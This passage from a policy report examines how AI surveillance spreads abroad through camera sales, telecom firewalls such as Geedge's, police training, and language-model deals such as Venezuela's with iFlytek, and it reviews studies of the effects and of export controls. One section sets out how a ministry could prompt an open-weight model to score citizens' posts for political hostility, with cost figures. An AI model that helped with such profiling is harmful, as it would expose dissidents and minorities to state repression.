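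Western companies also sell safe-city systems. In 2019 the American company Honeywell announced a contract for Egypt's new administrative capital, with more than 6,000 cameras and software that it said could spot suspicious people. Honeywell didn't explain in the announcement whether the software followed a simple rule, such as flagging people who climb fences, or used a model to score behaviour.

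### Cameras sold through distributors

Most surveillance cameras cross borders without any agreement between governments. Manufacturers ship them to distributors, who sell them to any buyer, and local installers put them up. The buyer operates the cameras and usually stores the footage on its own recorders. Any trait-inference function is already in the camera or its software when it leaves the factory, so a buyer can get it without asking for it.

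Tiandy, the Chinese company whose 2020 software kit listed "the Uyghurs" as a possible race, sells to Iran this way. FDD's *Targeting Tiandy* (2022) names its Iranian distributor as Faragostar Persia Electronics and says Tiandy runs an eight-person office in Tehran. Customers can order dozens of models, including face recognition terminals, from the Iranian website. IPVM obtained contract documents showing that Tiandy supplied the Revolutionary Guards, the police and the army in 2021. CPO Magazine's *Chinese Company Found to be Selling Video Surveillance Systems to Iran* reports that the five-year contract covered cameras and video recorders, but that little is known about the rest of the order.

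It is unclear whether the equipment that reached Iran could label ethnicity, and there is no evidence that Iranian police used such a function. It would have been of little use to them without changes. One function in the kit scores each face from 0 to 100 and treats anyone above 50 as an ethnic minority, meaning not Han Chinese, so it should flag nearly everyone on a street in Tehran. To pick out Kurds or Baluch, Tiandy or its customer would have needed a new classifier and thousands of labelled photographs. Tiandy's website warned that the ethnicity statistics from one of its cameras were "imprecise".

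FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank that was arguing for sanctions, also linked Tiandy to the 2022 crackdown on Iranian protesters. Its evidence is that Tiandy had supplied the security forces and that Iranian officials had threatened to identify protesters with cameras. Tiandy's cameras plausibly played a part, but FDD's memo doesn't trace any arrest to one.

Dahua has offered a function that would work in more places. In July 2023 IPVM reported that the company was marketing cameras in Europe, including in Germany and France, with software that sorted people by skin colour into black, white and yellow. Dahua defended this as a basic feature of a smart security system. An operator could use it to search video for every black man who passed a station entrance on a given afternoon, without knowing anyone's name.

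IPVM's evidence was product documentation, which shows only that the function was offered. No one has established how many European buyers received it, whether any were public bodies, or whether anyone switched it on. An operator can turn on such a feature from a menu, and there would be no record of it outside the control room. Many owners may not know that their cameras have it.

French police had access to a similar function from a non-Chinese supplier. In 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had bought video-analysis software in 2015 from BriefCam, an Israeli company, and that it came with face recognition, which French law allows only in narrow circumstances. The software can also filter people in a video by apparent sex and by clothing. Sex is a mild example of an inferred trait, but as in Dahua's sales, the police bought a tool for searching footage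 and received more functions than the public knew about.

### Equipment inside telecom networks

Network-monitoring systems work because the traffic of millions of people passes through a few buildings. Encryption hides what someone reads on a website, but the first message of an encrypted connection usually contains the site's name. Equipment on the line can record the name or cut the connection. It can also flag likely use of a VPN, a tool that hides which sites a person visits, because VPN traffic has recognisable patterns.

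The best evidence on this trade comes from a leak at Geedge Networks, a Beijing company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's "Great Firewall". Reporters and researchers from groups including Amnesty International and the Tor Project spent almost a year studying about 100,000 documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). They identified four foreign clients, starting with Kazakhstan, followed by Ethiopia around 2021 and Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. The documents also mention a fifth client without naming it.

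The research group InterSecLab argues that governments can now buy a national firewall from Geedge instead of spending years building one, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. Geedge's customers also benefit from continuing research at MESA Lab, a Chinese state laboratory that works with the company.

Pakistan's is the best-documented case of who pays for and installs these systems, thanks to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025). Pakistan held no public tender for the new system. Media reports suggest that the government took an initial five billion rupees (about $18 million) from a fund meant for technology research. ELINC, a Chinese state company, shipped servers. It belongs to the same state group as CEIEC, Venezuela's safe-city contractor. A Pakistani company, A Hamson, helped install and maintain the system at telephone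 exchanges and at a landing station for undersea internet cables. Geedge initially reused hardware left by Sandvine, the Canadian company it replaced.

The documents indicate that internet providers in Myanmar host the equipment. One of them, Frontiir, had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain, and denied helping with censorship or surveillance. Lantern (2026) used an AI model to extract the names of other operators from the leak, including Safaricom Ethiopia and three mobile companies in Myanmar. Those names still need checking against the original documents.

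Pakistan's telecom regulator runs the system there. Global Voices, citing InterSecLab's findings, reports that Geedge's staff in China also manage clients' systems remotely, and that students at MESA Lab have received data about clients' internet users.

*Geedge Cases*, a separate analysis by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, partly supports this. They searched the 572 gigabytes of data that activists published in September 2025 and extracted 6.9 million working domain names. In MESA Lab's code repositories, they found long lists of site names in files marked E21, Geedge's code for Ethiopia. The lists seem to come from network taps. Ethiopian traffic data therefore probably reached the laboratory, but the lists don't reveal who visited the sites, so they don't show that individuals' records did too.

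The same researchers tried to connect to every domain from inside Pakistan and Myanmar, 25 times each. They found 113,796 domains blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. This confirms that someone was censoring the web in both countries, but the test can't show whose equipment broke the connections.

In Pakistan, the system can show which websites a person visited and which phone and SIM card they used, with help from the national identity database. In a Xinjiang project that began in 2022, Geedge tested further functions using a dashboard called Cyber Narrator. The table sorts the main functions by whether they infer anything.

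| Function | What the operator gets | Where documented | Does it infer a trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sites and VPNs | Connections that fail | Pakistan, Myanmar | No |
| Browsing log linked to a SIM card | One person's list of sites | Pakistan | No, it identifies and records |
| Alert when a chosen person enters an area, changes SIM card or calls abroad | A warning about a known target | Xinjiang | No, though it treats ordinary acts as suspicious |
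| Map of where a monitored group is | A warning of an unusual gathering | Xinjiang | Only about a crowd |
| Relationship graph from contacts, online groups, apps and sites | A person's likely associates | Xinjiang | Yes, if officials use it to label the person |

The relationship graph and the dashboard's broader aim of analysing people's lifestyle patterns come closest to trait inference. If someone who has never declared a political view belongs to the same chat groups as ten known activists, an analyst or a model can infer that the person is an activist too. Xinjiang's policing platform similarly flagged people for their relatives' foreign contacts.

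It isn't clear whether Geedge's foreign clients have the relationship graph. Lantern found an internal memo showing that Cyber Narrator began as a console for checking network performance, so a client could have the same dashboard with fewer functions. But a supplier with remote access can add features through a software update, and a log of everyone's browsing provides the data needed to build a relationship graph.

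European and Gulf companies use the same route. Pakistan's other system, which intercepts calls and messages, combines software from the German company Utimaco with monitoring centres from Datafusion, based in the United Arab Emirates. Phone companies had to buy and install it as a condition of their licences, so they, and probably their customers, paid for it. It can monitor more than four million people at once, and Amnesty International found no court record of a warrant for the information it holds. Amnesty describes interception and location tracking, but no trait inference.

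### Training, standards and police cooperation

Police officers learn about surveillance tools from other police officers. A Huawei case study described a driver who killed someone in a hit-and-run in Belgrade and fled to China. Serbian police sent a photograph, and Chinese police used face recognition to find him within three days. Serbia later bought Huawei cameras for Belgrade. Huawei had an interest in telling the story this way, and it removed the page after the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, drew attention to it in 2019. But it's a plausible account of how a successful joint case can lead to a purchase.

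China has since organised this kind of contact on a large scale. At a police forum in Lianyungang in September 2024, the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, said that China had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the past year and would train another 3,000 in the next. Freedom House found in 2018 that officials from 36 of the 65 countries it assessed had attended Chinese seminars on managing the media and online information. These figures don't show what participants learned about AI or whether they used it at home.

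The host usually pays for foreign police training courses. The courses don't include installing equipment, and trainees use whatever their own government owns. Little data crosses borders unless two forces work on a case together, as in Belgrade. Courses can spread trait inference by teaching police what to look for. For example, a course could teach officers to treat VPN use as a warning sign, and they could apply that with equipment from any supplier. Nobody has shown that foreign training led a police force to adopt trait inference.

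Democracies run similar courses. In 2020 Privacy International published documents showing that the European Union's police training agency, CEPOL, had taught Algerian officers to use fake accounts to investigate people on social media. Algeria is an autocracy, and its police could use the technique against dissidents as well as criminals.

Belarus, a much smaller supplier, has combined training with sales. In 2021 Venezuela's interior ministry signed a memorandum with a subsidiary of Synesis, a company whose software helped Belarusian police find protesters. In 2023 the admiral in charge of Venezuela's camera network watched a demonstration at police headquarters in Minsk. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that the software recognises faces and number plates and detects crowds, and that the demonstration for Venezuelan officials used a picture of a protest in Caracas. They couldn't establish whether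 Venezuela bought the software.

Technical standards reach further than individual sales because they shape products before anyone buys them. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were writing proposals for face recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Under one draft, systems should be able to store features including race and skin colour. ITU standards are voluntary, but many African, Middle Eastern and Asian governments adopt them as policy because they lack the resources to write their own.

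A race field in a database has to be filled in, either by hand or with a classifier. If buyers' tenders specify products that meet the standard, manufacturers have a reason to build the classifier and include it in every camera, as China's police standards encouraged them to do at home. It is unknown whether the ITU draft had this effect abroad.

### Language models and Venezuela's agreement

In September 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives money from Australia's defence department, warned in *Warning signals* (2026) that Venezuela was about to import a new generation of Chinese surveillance technology. The report concerns a memorandum of understanding that Venezuela signed in July 2025 with iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition. iFlytek also supplies language models for China's censorship and court systems, according to Infobae's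 *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026). Delcy Rodríguez, who negotiated the deal as vice-president, has been acting president since American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

Venezuela already holds an unusual amount of data on its citizens, much of it because of an earlier Chinese supplier. Most Venezuelans have depended on a "fatherland card" for subsidised food and other benefits. In 2017, as part of a $70 million security programme, the government hired that supplier, ZTE, to build the card's database, which the state telecom company Cantv runs, according to Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*. The database stores information such as family, income, property, medical history, social media presence and party membership, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet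 de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018), which draws on Reuters. Venezuela also had help from a Mexican company, Soltein, which built the food distribution database that Cantv took over in 2016, according to AidData.

The card records traits more than it infers them. It stores party membership, and scans of the card at ruling-party kiosks on election day help the party see who has turned up. These records would make good training data for a model that learns what party members have in common and then scores everyone else for loyalty. Azpúrua and Puyosa didn't find such a model, but they did find that the system can map the connections of people who never registered, because users have to enter details about others.

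Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns* (2026) reports that, according to ASPI, iFlytek's technology could be used to merge government databases into individual risk profiles and to automate censorship. ASPI acknowledges that there is no public evidence of Chinese AI operating in Venezuela's surveillance system.

The agreement is weaker evidence than ASPI's summary suggests. The summary describes an agreement to acquire surveillance tools, but the memorandum's declared purposes include tourism, agriculture and health, according to ANKASAM, a Turkish think tank. ASPI infers the surveillance purpose from separate statements by Venezuelan officials. Memorandums of understanding also rarely oblige anyone to buy anything, so the deal is evidence only of an intention. The Atlantic Council told a US congressional commission that the Trump administration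 has demanded that Rodríguez wind down the Chinese presence in the country, so Washington may now stop the deal.

Infobae describes it as Venezuela's first known deal for Chinese AI capacity rather than just hardware. This is true only of language models, since the Hikvision equipment in Los Teques already included facial recognition AI.

A government no longer needs a specialist vendor such as iFlytek to classify people's posts. An official can load an open-weight model onto the ministry's own computers and write an instruction such as "rate how hostile this person is to the government". To rate a different trait, the official rewrites the instruction, whereas an older classifier would have needed a new set of hand-labelled posts.

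The computing is cheap. If a ministry has 100 posts from each of a million people, and each post with its instruction takes up 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the input totals 10 billion tokens.

1,000,000 people × 100 posts × 100 tokens = 10 billion tokens

Reading every post once would cost $2,000 at a hypothetical price of $0.20 per million tokens, which is plausible for a small model. Reading every post ten times would cost $20,000. Some of the labels would be wrong, as they were in the tests on American users, but at that price the errors would not stop a state from trying.

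An agency that uses a commercial interface needs even less equipment, because the model runs on the provider's computers. The agency pays per use and sends its data abroad to the provider, which can see the requests and close the account.

Neither option supplies the data, so someone still has to gather the posts and match accounts to names. Vendors sell tools for that, but governments with cooperative phone companies need these tools less. Azpúrua and Puyosa report that in 2021 the Venezuelan subsidiary of Spain's Telefónica gave the authorities access to communications on more than 1.5 million lines, about a fifth of its customers.

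China has gone furthest in using language models for the state, to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads, according to ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025). The best-documented cases elsewhere come from Israel. In March 2025 The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages so officers could ask it about people under surveillance. It was unclear whether the model was in use. A month earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the Israeli army was using commercial AI, including OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's cloud, where it also transcribed and translated intercepted communications. Transcription turns calls into text that a model can classify, though it isn't itself trait inference.

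There is no well-documented case of a government outside China using an open-weight model to infer people's politics. This is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because downloading a model involves no tender, shipment or export licence. Figures on the popularity of models don't help either. RAND found that visits to the websites of Chinese language models rose by 460% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, but that growth came from people using chatbots. A ministry running the model on its own servers wouldn't appear in the figures.

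### Cost, visibility and dependence

| Route | Cost to the buyer | What outsiders can see | Dependence on the supplier | Documented trait inference abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-city contract | $126 million in Uganda, $1.2 billion in Venezuela | The launch, but often not the terms | High, for maintenance and upgrades | None for Chinese platforms |
| Cameras through distributors | Low, and easy to spread over time | Product manuals, sometimes contracts | Low once installed | Offered, use unknown |
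| Network monitoring | About $18 million to start in Pakistan | Almost nothing before the leak | High, for updates and licences | None confirmed |
| Training and standards | Little or nothing | Events and drafts, but not lessons | Low | None |
| Open-weight language model | Thousands of dollars in computing for a large batch of posts | Almost nothing | None after the download | None confirmed |
| Commercial language model | Pay by use | The provider sees requests, the public doesn't | High, since the provider can cut off access | None confirmed |

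The costs aren't directly comparable, because the price of a safe city includes the cameras, while a language model classifies data that the state must already have. They do show that trait-inference software is now among the cheapest parts of a surveillance system. According to *Getting Ahead of Digital Repression*, digital authoritarianism is spreading to a wide range of countries because repressive technology, mainly from China but also from Russia, is becoming cheaper and more widely available.

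A supplier, and sometimes its government, can cut off clients that depend on it. Geedge used licensing software from a subsidiary of the French company Thales to put time limits on clients' access, so a client that doesn't renew could lose the system. Amnesty International says Geedge's machines won't run without the Thales component, but Thales says they don't rely on it. If Amnesty is right, a French company has some influence over censorship in Pakistan. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 after reports that the unit was using the company's cloud for mass surveillance of phone calls.

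Dependence also puts the buyer at risk. A government that lets a foreign company manage its firewall remotely gives that company, and potentially Beijing, a view of the country's citizens and officials. Some governments may therefore prefer an open-weight model, even a less accurate one, because they can keep the data on their own computers.

The routes also build on one another. Cameras, identity cards and telecom taps, which are expensive and hard to hide, produce the records that a cheap, nearly invisible model can sort. If Caracas drops the iFlytek agreement under American pressure but keeps its card database and intercepts, it could download another model and continue the surveillance.

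## What imported systems change in the countries that buy them

In the strongest study on this question, Carter and Carter found that digital repression rose in autocracies after they received Huawei technology but did not rise consistently in democracies. The study covers Huawei's projects in general, most of them telecoms equipment, so its findings concern a category even broader than AI surveillance. No study has measured what changes when a country imports trait inference.

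### Why a simple comparison misleads

If countries with Huawei equipment censor the internet more than countries without it, the equipment may or may not be the cause. A government that already planned to censor had a reason to buy it, and might have censored just as much with another company's equipment. Recipients of Huawei technology also tend to be poorer, more populous and closer to China than other countries, and any of these differences could affect repression.

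Comparing each country before and after its purchase removes the differences between countries that stay constant. But many governments learned to block websites and monitor social media in the 2000s and 2010s, whether or not they bought from Huawei, so some of the rise in these practices after a purchase would have happened anyway. To isolate the effect, researchers need to know what the same country would have done without the purchase, which nobody can observe.

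### How Carter and Carter estimate the missing path

Carter and Carter use a method called generalised synthetic control, which predicts that path from other countries. Their data are V-Dem experts' yearly ratings on four of the questions behind Feldstein's repression index: website filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online content. The method then works as follows:

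1. A country counts as a recipient from the first year in which it gets a Huawei transfer above a set value. Carter and Carter repeat the analysis with five thresholds. Forty countries passed the lowest, $250,000, and 19 passed the highest, $10 million.
2. They split countries into autocracies and democracies at 0.42 on V-Dem's polyarchy index, and compare recipients only with countries in the same group that received nothing.
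3. They hide each recipient's ratings from the transfer onwards. A model fills the gaps with predictions, using patterns among the non-recipients and the recipient's own earlier years, of which it needs at least five.
4. They subtract the predicted ratings from the actual ones and average the differences across countries and years.

In simplified form, the model is:

rating = effect × (country is a recipient) + controls + (country's sensitivity × common trends) + error

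The common trends are changes that affect many countries at once, such as the spread of social media. The model estimates these trends from the data, along with how strongly each country responds. For example, suppose a country's filtering rose 1.5 times as fast as the common trend before its transfer. If the trend then rises by 0.2, the model predicts that filtering would rise by 0.3 without the transfer. If the actual rise is 0.7, the estimated effect of the transfer is 0.4.

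The controls include protests, coups, presidential elections, income and access to electricity. The method can therefore account for a country that was already becoming more repressive, as long as that trend appears in the earlier ratings.

### Effects in autocracies and democracies

The table gives the results for transfers of at least $1 million. Higher numbers mean more repression. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

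| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.58) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.63) | −0.13 (−0.39 to 0.14) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.72) | 0.20 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.36) | −0.18 (−0.52 to 0.16) |

In autocracies, all four intervals lie above zero. In democracies, they all include it.

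The average autocracy scores 0.94 for filtering, about the same as Uganda in 2021, and the average democracy scores −1.28, about the same as France. An effect of 0.40 is therefore a little under a fifth of the gap between the two. Carter and Carter put the effects on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20–25% of the gap between autocracies and democracies, but for filtering, only transfers above $10 million have an effect that large. They put the effect on arrests at about 10% of the gap.

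The effects generally take a year or two to appear, which fits the time needed to install equipment, and then hold steady or grow slightly. After ten years, the rise in shutdowns is about 35% of the gap between regimes. Larger transfers mostly go with larger effects, except for arrests, where the estimate for transfers above $10 million falls to 0.13 and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

The difference between autocracies and democracies is clear for filtering and shutdowns but weak for social media monitoring, the outcome closest to AI surveillance. The monitoring estimates for the two regime types differ by 0.19, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.21. At the $250,000 threshold, the estimates are closer, at 0.28 for autocracies and 0.21 for democracies. Carter and Carter describe the effects in democracies as minimal, at about 3% of the gap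 between regimes. That fits filtering but not monitoring, where the democratic estimate is half the autocratic one. Democracies may well monitor more after buying from Huawei, but the data are too noisy to tell.

### Objections to the estimates

V-Dem's experts might rate a country as more repressive simply because it has many Chinese projects. Carter and Carter tested for this bias by replacing Huawei transfers in their analysis with Chinese aid, weapons and official finance. None of these had a similar effect on the ratings. The results also held with Freedom House's internet freedom scores, although these cover fewer countries and years.

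Carter and Carter also tested whether better networks of any kind make repression easier, and found no such effect from internet use, broadband subscriptions or fixed telephone lines. To check their model, they hid some of the years before each transfer and had it predict the ratings for those years. The predictions matched the real ratings.

These tests don't rule out the possibility that a government decided to repress and bought equipment in the same year. The decision wouldn't show in the government's earlier ratings, so the model would attribute all of its effects to Huawei. The weapons result offers some reassurance, since a government preparing a general crackdown might also buy arms, but one that mainly wanted to control the internet would buy telecoms equipment without buying arms.

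Carter and Carter call their estimates a lower bound. Huawei's contracts are often secret, so some countries in the comparison group probably received unrecorded transfers, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. But the estimates are a lower bound only if no other bias pushes them upwards, and they would be biased upwards if governments bought the systems because they already intended to repress.

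The study also can't show which equipment matters, because Carter and Carter know the value of each transfer but little about its contents. A $300,000 project might be a training course. Huawei's networks could plausibly enable filtering, because they often include devices that inspect traffic. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries and linked them to censorship in at least 18. Filtering of this kind doesn't require AI. Neither does a shutdown, since a government can order phone companies to switch off service.

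### Elections after purchases during unrest

Beraja and colleagues study AI surveillance more directly, by tracking deals for surveillance AI, but their evidence on its effects is weaker. They measured election quality with NELDA, a dataset on national elections that records, among other things, whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether monitors were present. A country that holds no elections gets the lowest score. They compared scores from around 2006 with those from around 2019.

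Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in election quality. A one-standard-deviation increase in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.56 points in election quality (standard error 0.21), which is large given that scores among weaker regimes have a standard deviation of 0.6. The estimated decline stays between 0.53 and 0.70 points after controls for total AI imports, unrest, trade and GDP. Among mature democracies, there was no consistent relationship.

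The economists think the purchases and the worse elections may both result from a regime's decision to tighten control, and they don't present the decline as an effect of the technology. A ruler who faces protests might ban an opposition party and order cameras in the same month, and the elections would have been unfair even without the cameras. The comparison also spans two periods more than a decade apart, so some elections may have worsened before the purchase. When the economists looked at the two years after each purchase, they again found a decline. This is better evidence that the purchase came first, but a common cause could still explain both.

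Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar fall, of 0.67 points, but this estimate is much less certain (standard error 0.36). If the link is real for both suppliers, either surveillance AI from any country weakens elections or the buyers' intentions matter more than what they buy. These results are not evidence that Chinese systems do more damage than American ones.

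The economists also counted how many of the weaker regimes became consolidated democracies. One of the 21 that bought an above-median amount of surveillance AI during unrest did, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The technology may help rulers stay in power, but with so few cases, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Rulers who have surveillance technology can still lose power. Feldstein and Joshi point to Bangladesh and Nepal, where young protesters who organised on social media forced leaders out of office.

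### Motives and constraints

Carter and Carter explain the difference between regimes partly by motive. Between 1960 and 1989, about 70% of autocrats who lost power did so through coups or assassinations, and 25% through elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure. From 1990 to 2021, the shares were 25% and 68%. Autocrats therefore have more reason than before to stop people from organising, whereas elected leaders have more to gain from cheap internet access. In Costa Rica, for example, the share of people online rose from 36.5% in 2010 to 82.7% in 2021, partly because of Huawei.

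This argument does not fit well with the rest of the paper. Carter and Carter found that autocracies don't receive more from Huawei than similar democracies, so any difference in motive must affect how governments use the equipment, not how much they buy. If autocrats do buy in order to repress, the estimates partly reflect that intention, which the method was meant to exclude.

The second explanation is constraint, and the main example given is Costa Rica. In 2018 the new president, Carlos Alvarado, quietly set up a Presidential Unit of Data Analysis, which collected confidential personal data from other government bodies. He later said it was meant to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado closed the unit.

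In this case, prosecutors and legislators stopped a president from pooling personal data, the step before risk scoring. The data came from government records and there is no sign that Huawei was involved, so the case doesn't show that they stopped the misuse of Huawei equipment. The unit had also existed for well over a year before the raid, so they punished the president's office afterwards but didn't prevent the collection.

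Uganda's 1995 constitution protects privacy, but the government used Huawei technology against opposition leaders and passed laws in 2010, 2011 and 2022 that widened its powers over private communications and online speech. Costa Rica had both rules and prosecutors willing to search the president's offices.

### Democracies where the constraints failed

Elections alone don't protect against the abuse of imported surveillance systems. In Zambia under President Edward Lungu, security forces reportedly used Huawei technology, with help from the company's engineers, to intercept journalists' encrypted messages and to track and arrest the journalists.

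Voters replaced Lungu in 2021, but the surveillance system remained. A separate safe-city project by ZTE has cost about $250 million, and its cameras reportedly recognise faces and number plates, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026). No specialised independent body oversees the AI. A 2021 law gives Zambians the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with significant effects, but if software flags someone and an officer decides to arrest them, the police can argue that the decision wasn't purely automated.

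India is a less convincing example. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of Carter and Carter's study, presents India as a democracy with weakened institutions and the world leader in internet shutdowns. But Indian officials can order any phone company to cut service, regardless of who made its equipment, so the shutdowns are weak evidence of Huawei's influence.

Carter and Carter also tested whether Huawei's effect in democracies depended on broader constraints on government, using V-Dem's ratings of civil society, the rule of law and the media. Governments were less likely to use Huawei transfers for digital repression where these constraints were strong. Those facing weak constraints turned to shutdowns and social media monitoring more than to filtering or arrests. Carter and Carter suggest that monitoring appeals to elected leaders because it is less conspicuous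 than an arrest.

They call these findings preliminary, and both sides of the comparison come from V-Dem's ratings. An expert who thinks a country has a free press may also assume that its government monitors people less. Still, the result fits the Zambian case and the monitoring estimates in the table. It suggests that the strength of courts and the press matters more than whether a country is just above or below a cut-off for democracy.

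### Buyers who can't use what they buy

Other researchers doubt that imported systems change much. A command centre needs trained operators, accurate records and money for repairs, which many buyers lack. Feldstein has documented several governments that struggled to use the digital repression tools they imported.

Some failures are mundane. Moyo (2026) reports in *Vandals target Gauteng's CCTV camera network* that thieves and vandals have disabled several cameras in a South African network that cost 124 million rand (roughly $7 million). Pakistan planned Islamabad's safe city after the 2008 bombing of the Marriott Hotel, but the project lapsed, and Huawei and the national identity agency finished it only in 2016, at a cost of $125 million, according to Digital Rights Monitor. In Zambia, some courts were still waiting for internet connections in July 2026.

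Most evidence on performance concerns crime. Governments and vendors justify safe cities by promising to reduce it, but the results are usually disappointing. Huawei said that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a report by the US think tank CSIS, compared this claim with Kenyan police figures, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. Nairobi recorded 7,434 crimes in 2017, up from 6,732 in 2014, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project. The city's population was growing by more than 3% a year, so crime per person hardly changed.

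Huawei replied that comparing crime before and after installation can be misleading, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*. That is true, but it applies equally to Huawei's own 46% figure. In a study of police cameras in Taipei, summarised in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, crime fell over the 27 months after installation, but it also fell in similar places without cameras. Only robbery fell significantly more where there were cameras.

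Tariq and colleagues used calls to Lahore's emergency helpline to compare the trend in street crime before and after surveillance cameras arrived. Street crime fell at first, but they found no reduction in the long run. They suggest that the police may have used the technology badly, or that the cameras covered too few roads.

Officials have claimed far more. The Punjab Police's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority 2024 Report* recorded a 13% fall in helpline calls about property crime for 2024. In March 2026 the authority credited its cameras and smart policing with a 74% fall in Lahore's crime, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc*. By September, when the network had reached all 41 of Punjab's districts, officials were claiming about 80%, The Express Tribune reported. They gave part of the credit to the police and a separate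 crime control department, so even if the figures are right, they don't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

Researchers on an Institute of Development Studies project covering 11 African countries found no compelling evidence that smart cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Court records show few resulting prosecutions, according to *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* by the law firm CMS.

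### Failing at crime and succeeding at repression

A system that doesn't reduce crime can still help a government watch its opponents. Reducing street crime requires watching a whole city and sending officers quickly every day, while following one opposition leader takes a few officers and, as in Uganda, perhaps some help from the supplier's engineers. Crime figures therefore don't show whether imported systems make repression easier.

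The African researchers think politics explains where the cameras are. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that the cameras cluster in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise and protests have taken place. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study, makes the same charge in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*. The pattern is suspicious, but protests tend to happen in city centres, where police would put cameras anyway. Comparing neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but different politics would be a better test.

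Limited capacity may also explain why some forms of repression rise more clearly than others. In autocracies, the estimates for filtering and shutdowns are more than four times their standard errors, while the estimate for monitoring is about 2.4 times its standard error. Blocking a website or cutting off the internet takes less skill than interpreting what millions of people post, so governments may get quicker and more consistent results from it.

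Cheaper AI could narrow that difference. Feldstein and Joshi argue that falling costs put AI within reach of states with less capacity. Language models do replace some scarce staff, since they can read posts that a ministry has no analysts for, but they can't repair cameras in Johannesburg. The capacity argument is therefore now stronger for street surveillance than for monitoring text. Carter and Carter's data end in 2017, too early to show this change.

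### The missing evidence on trait inference

None of these studies measures the effect of inferring traits. The data on Huawei and AI deals and the V-Dem ratings don't separate trait inference from other surveillance, and the crime studies evaluate cameras. Punjab's officials list predictive policing among their network's functions, but that could mean scoring people or only mapping the streets where crime is likely.

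The closest evidence comes from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which was never exported. The list seems to have changed whom the police arrested without making anyone safer. The effects could be larger in countries with less scrutiny of the police.

Testing the effect of an imported function would require knowing when an operator switched it on and finding a similar place with the same cameras but without the function. For instance, if a European rail company enabled Dahua's skin-colour filter at some stations and not others, researchers could compare whom the police stopped at each, before and after. They would need the operator's settings logs and police records of stops by ethnicity, which the police in many countries don't keep.

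## How export controls work and what they have stopped

None of the main export-control lists names software that labels people by ethnicity or scores them for risk. Governments can block such a sale only on other grounds, for example because the buyer is blacklisted or because officials learn that the system will be used for repression. Export controls have cut Chinese surveillance companies off from some American components and pushed at least one Western supplier out of markets where abuses occur. There is little evidence that the controls have stopped a police force from getting trait-inference technology it wanted.

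### Lists, named buyers and catch-alls

A list-based control applies to technical items described on a published list. The exporter compares its product with the description and, if they match, applies for a licence. It doesn't have to guess what the buyer intends, so the rule is easy to follow. But officials have to describe the technology in advance, and a small change in design can take a product outside the description.

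An end-user control applies to named buyers or uses, whatever the item. A hard drive that ships freely to a school needs a licence if it is going to a blacklisted police bureau. Buyers get around such controls by ordering through a company that isn't on the blacklist.

A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items when someone knows or suspects a harmful use. It can cover products that officials did not anticipate, but it relies on exporters to investigate their own customers and report sales they want to make.

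No international body enforces export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, agrees on common lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides on its own licences. In the EU, national agencies such as Germany's BAFA do this under a shared regulation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge in the United States, and the Ministry of Commerce is in charge in China. China and Israel are not members of Wassenaar, although Israel applies the lists voluntarily. Russia is a member and can block additions to the lists because the group decides by consensus.

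### What the Wassenaar lists cover

The Wassenaar lists cover equipment for intercepting communications but not cameras or software that analyses faces. Members added telecom interception systems in 2012, after Libya's government had used such tools, and added internet surveillance systems and hacking tools in 2013.

The entry for internet surveillance comes closest to trait inference. The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) describe it as covering systems that work on a national-scale network, extract and index what people send, search that content by personal identifiers, and map people's relationships. Geedge's relationship graph does something similar. A system needs a licence only if it does all these things, so a product that only blocks websites and logs visits falls outside the entry. Geedge also exports from China, where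 Wassenaar has no force.

### Europe and the word "covert"

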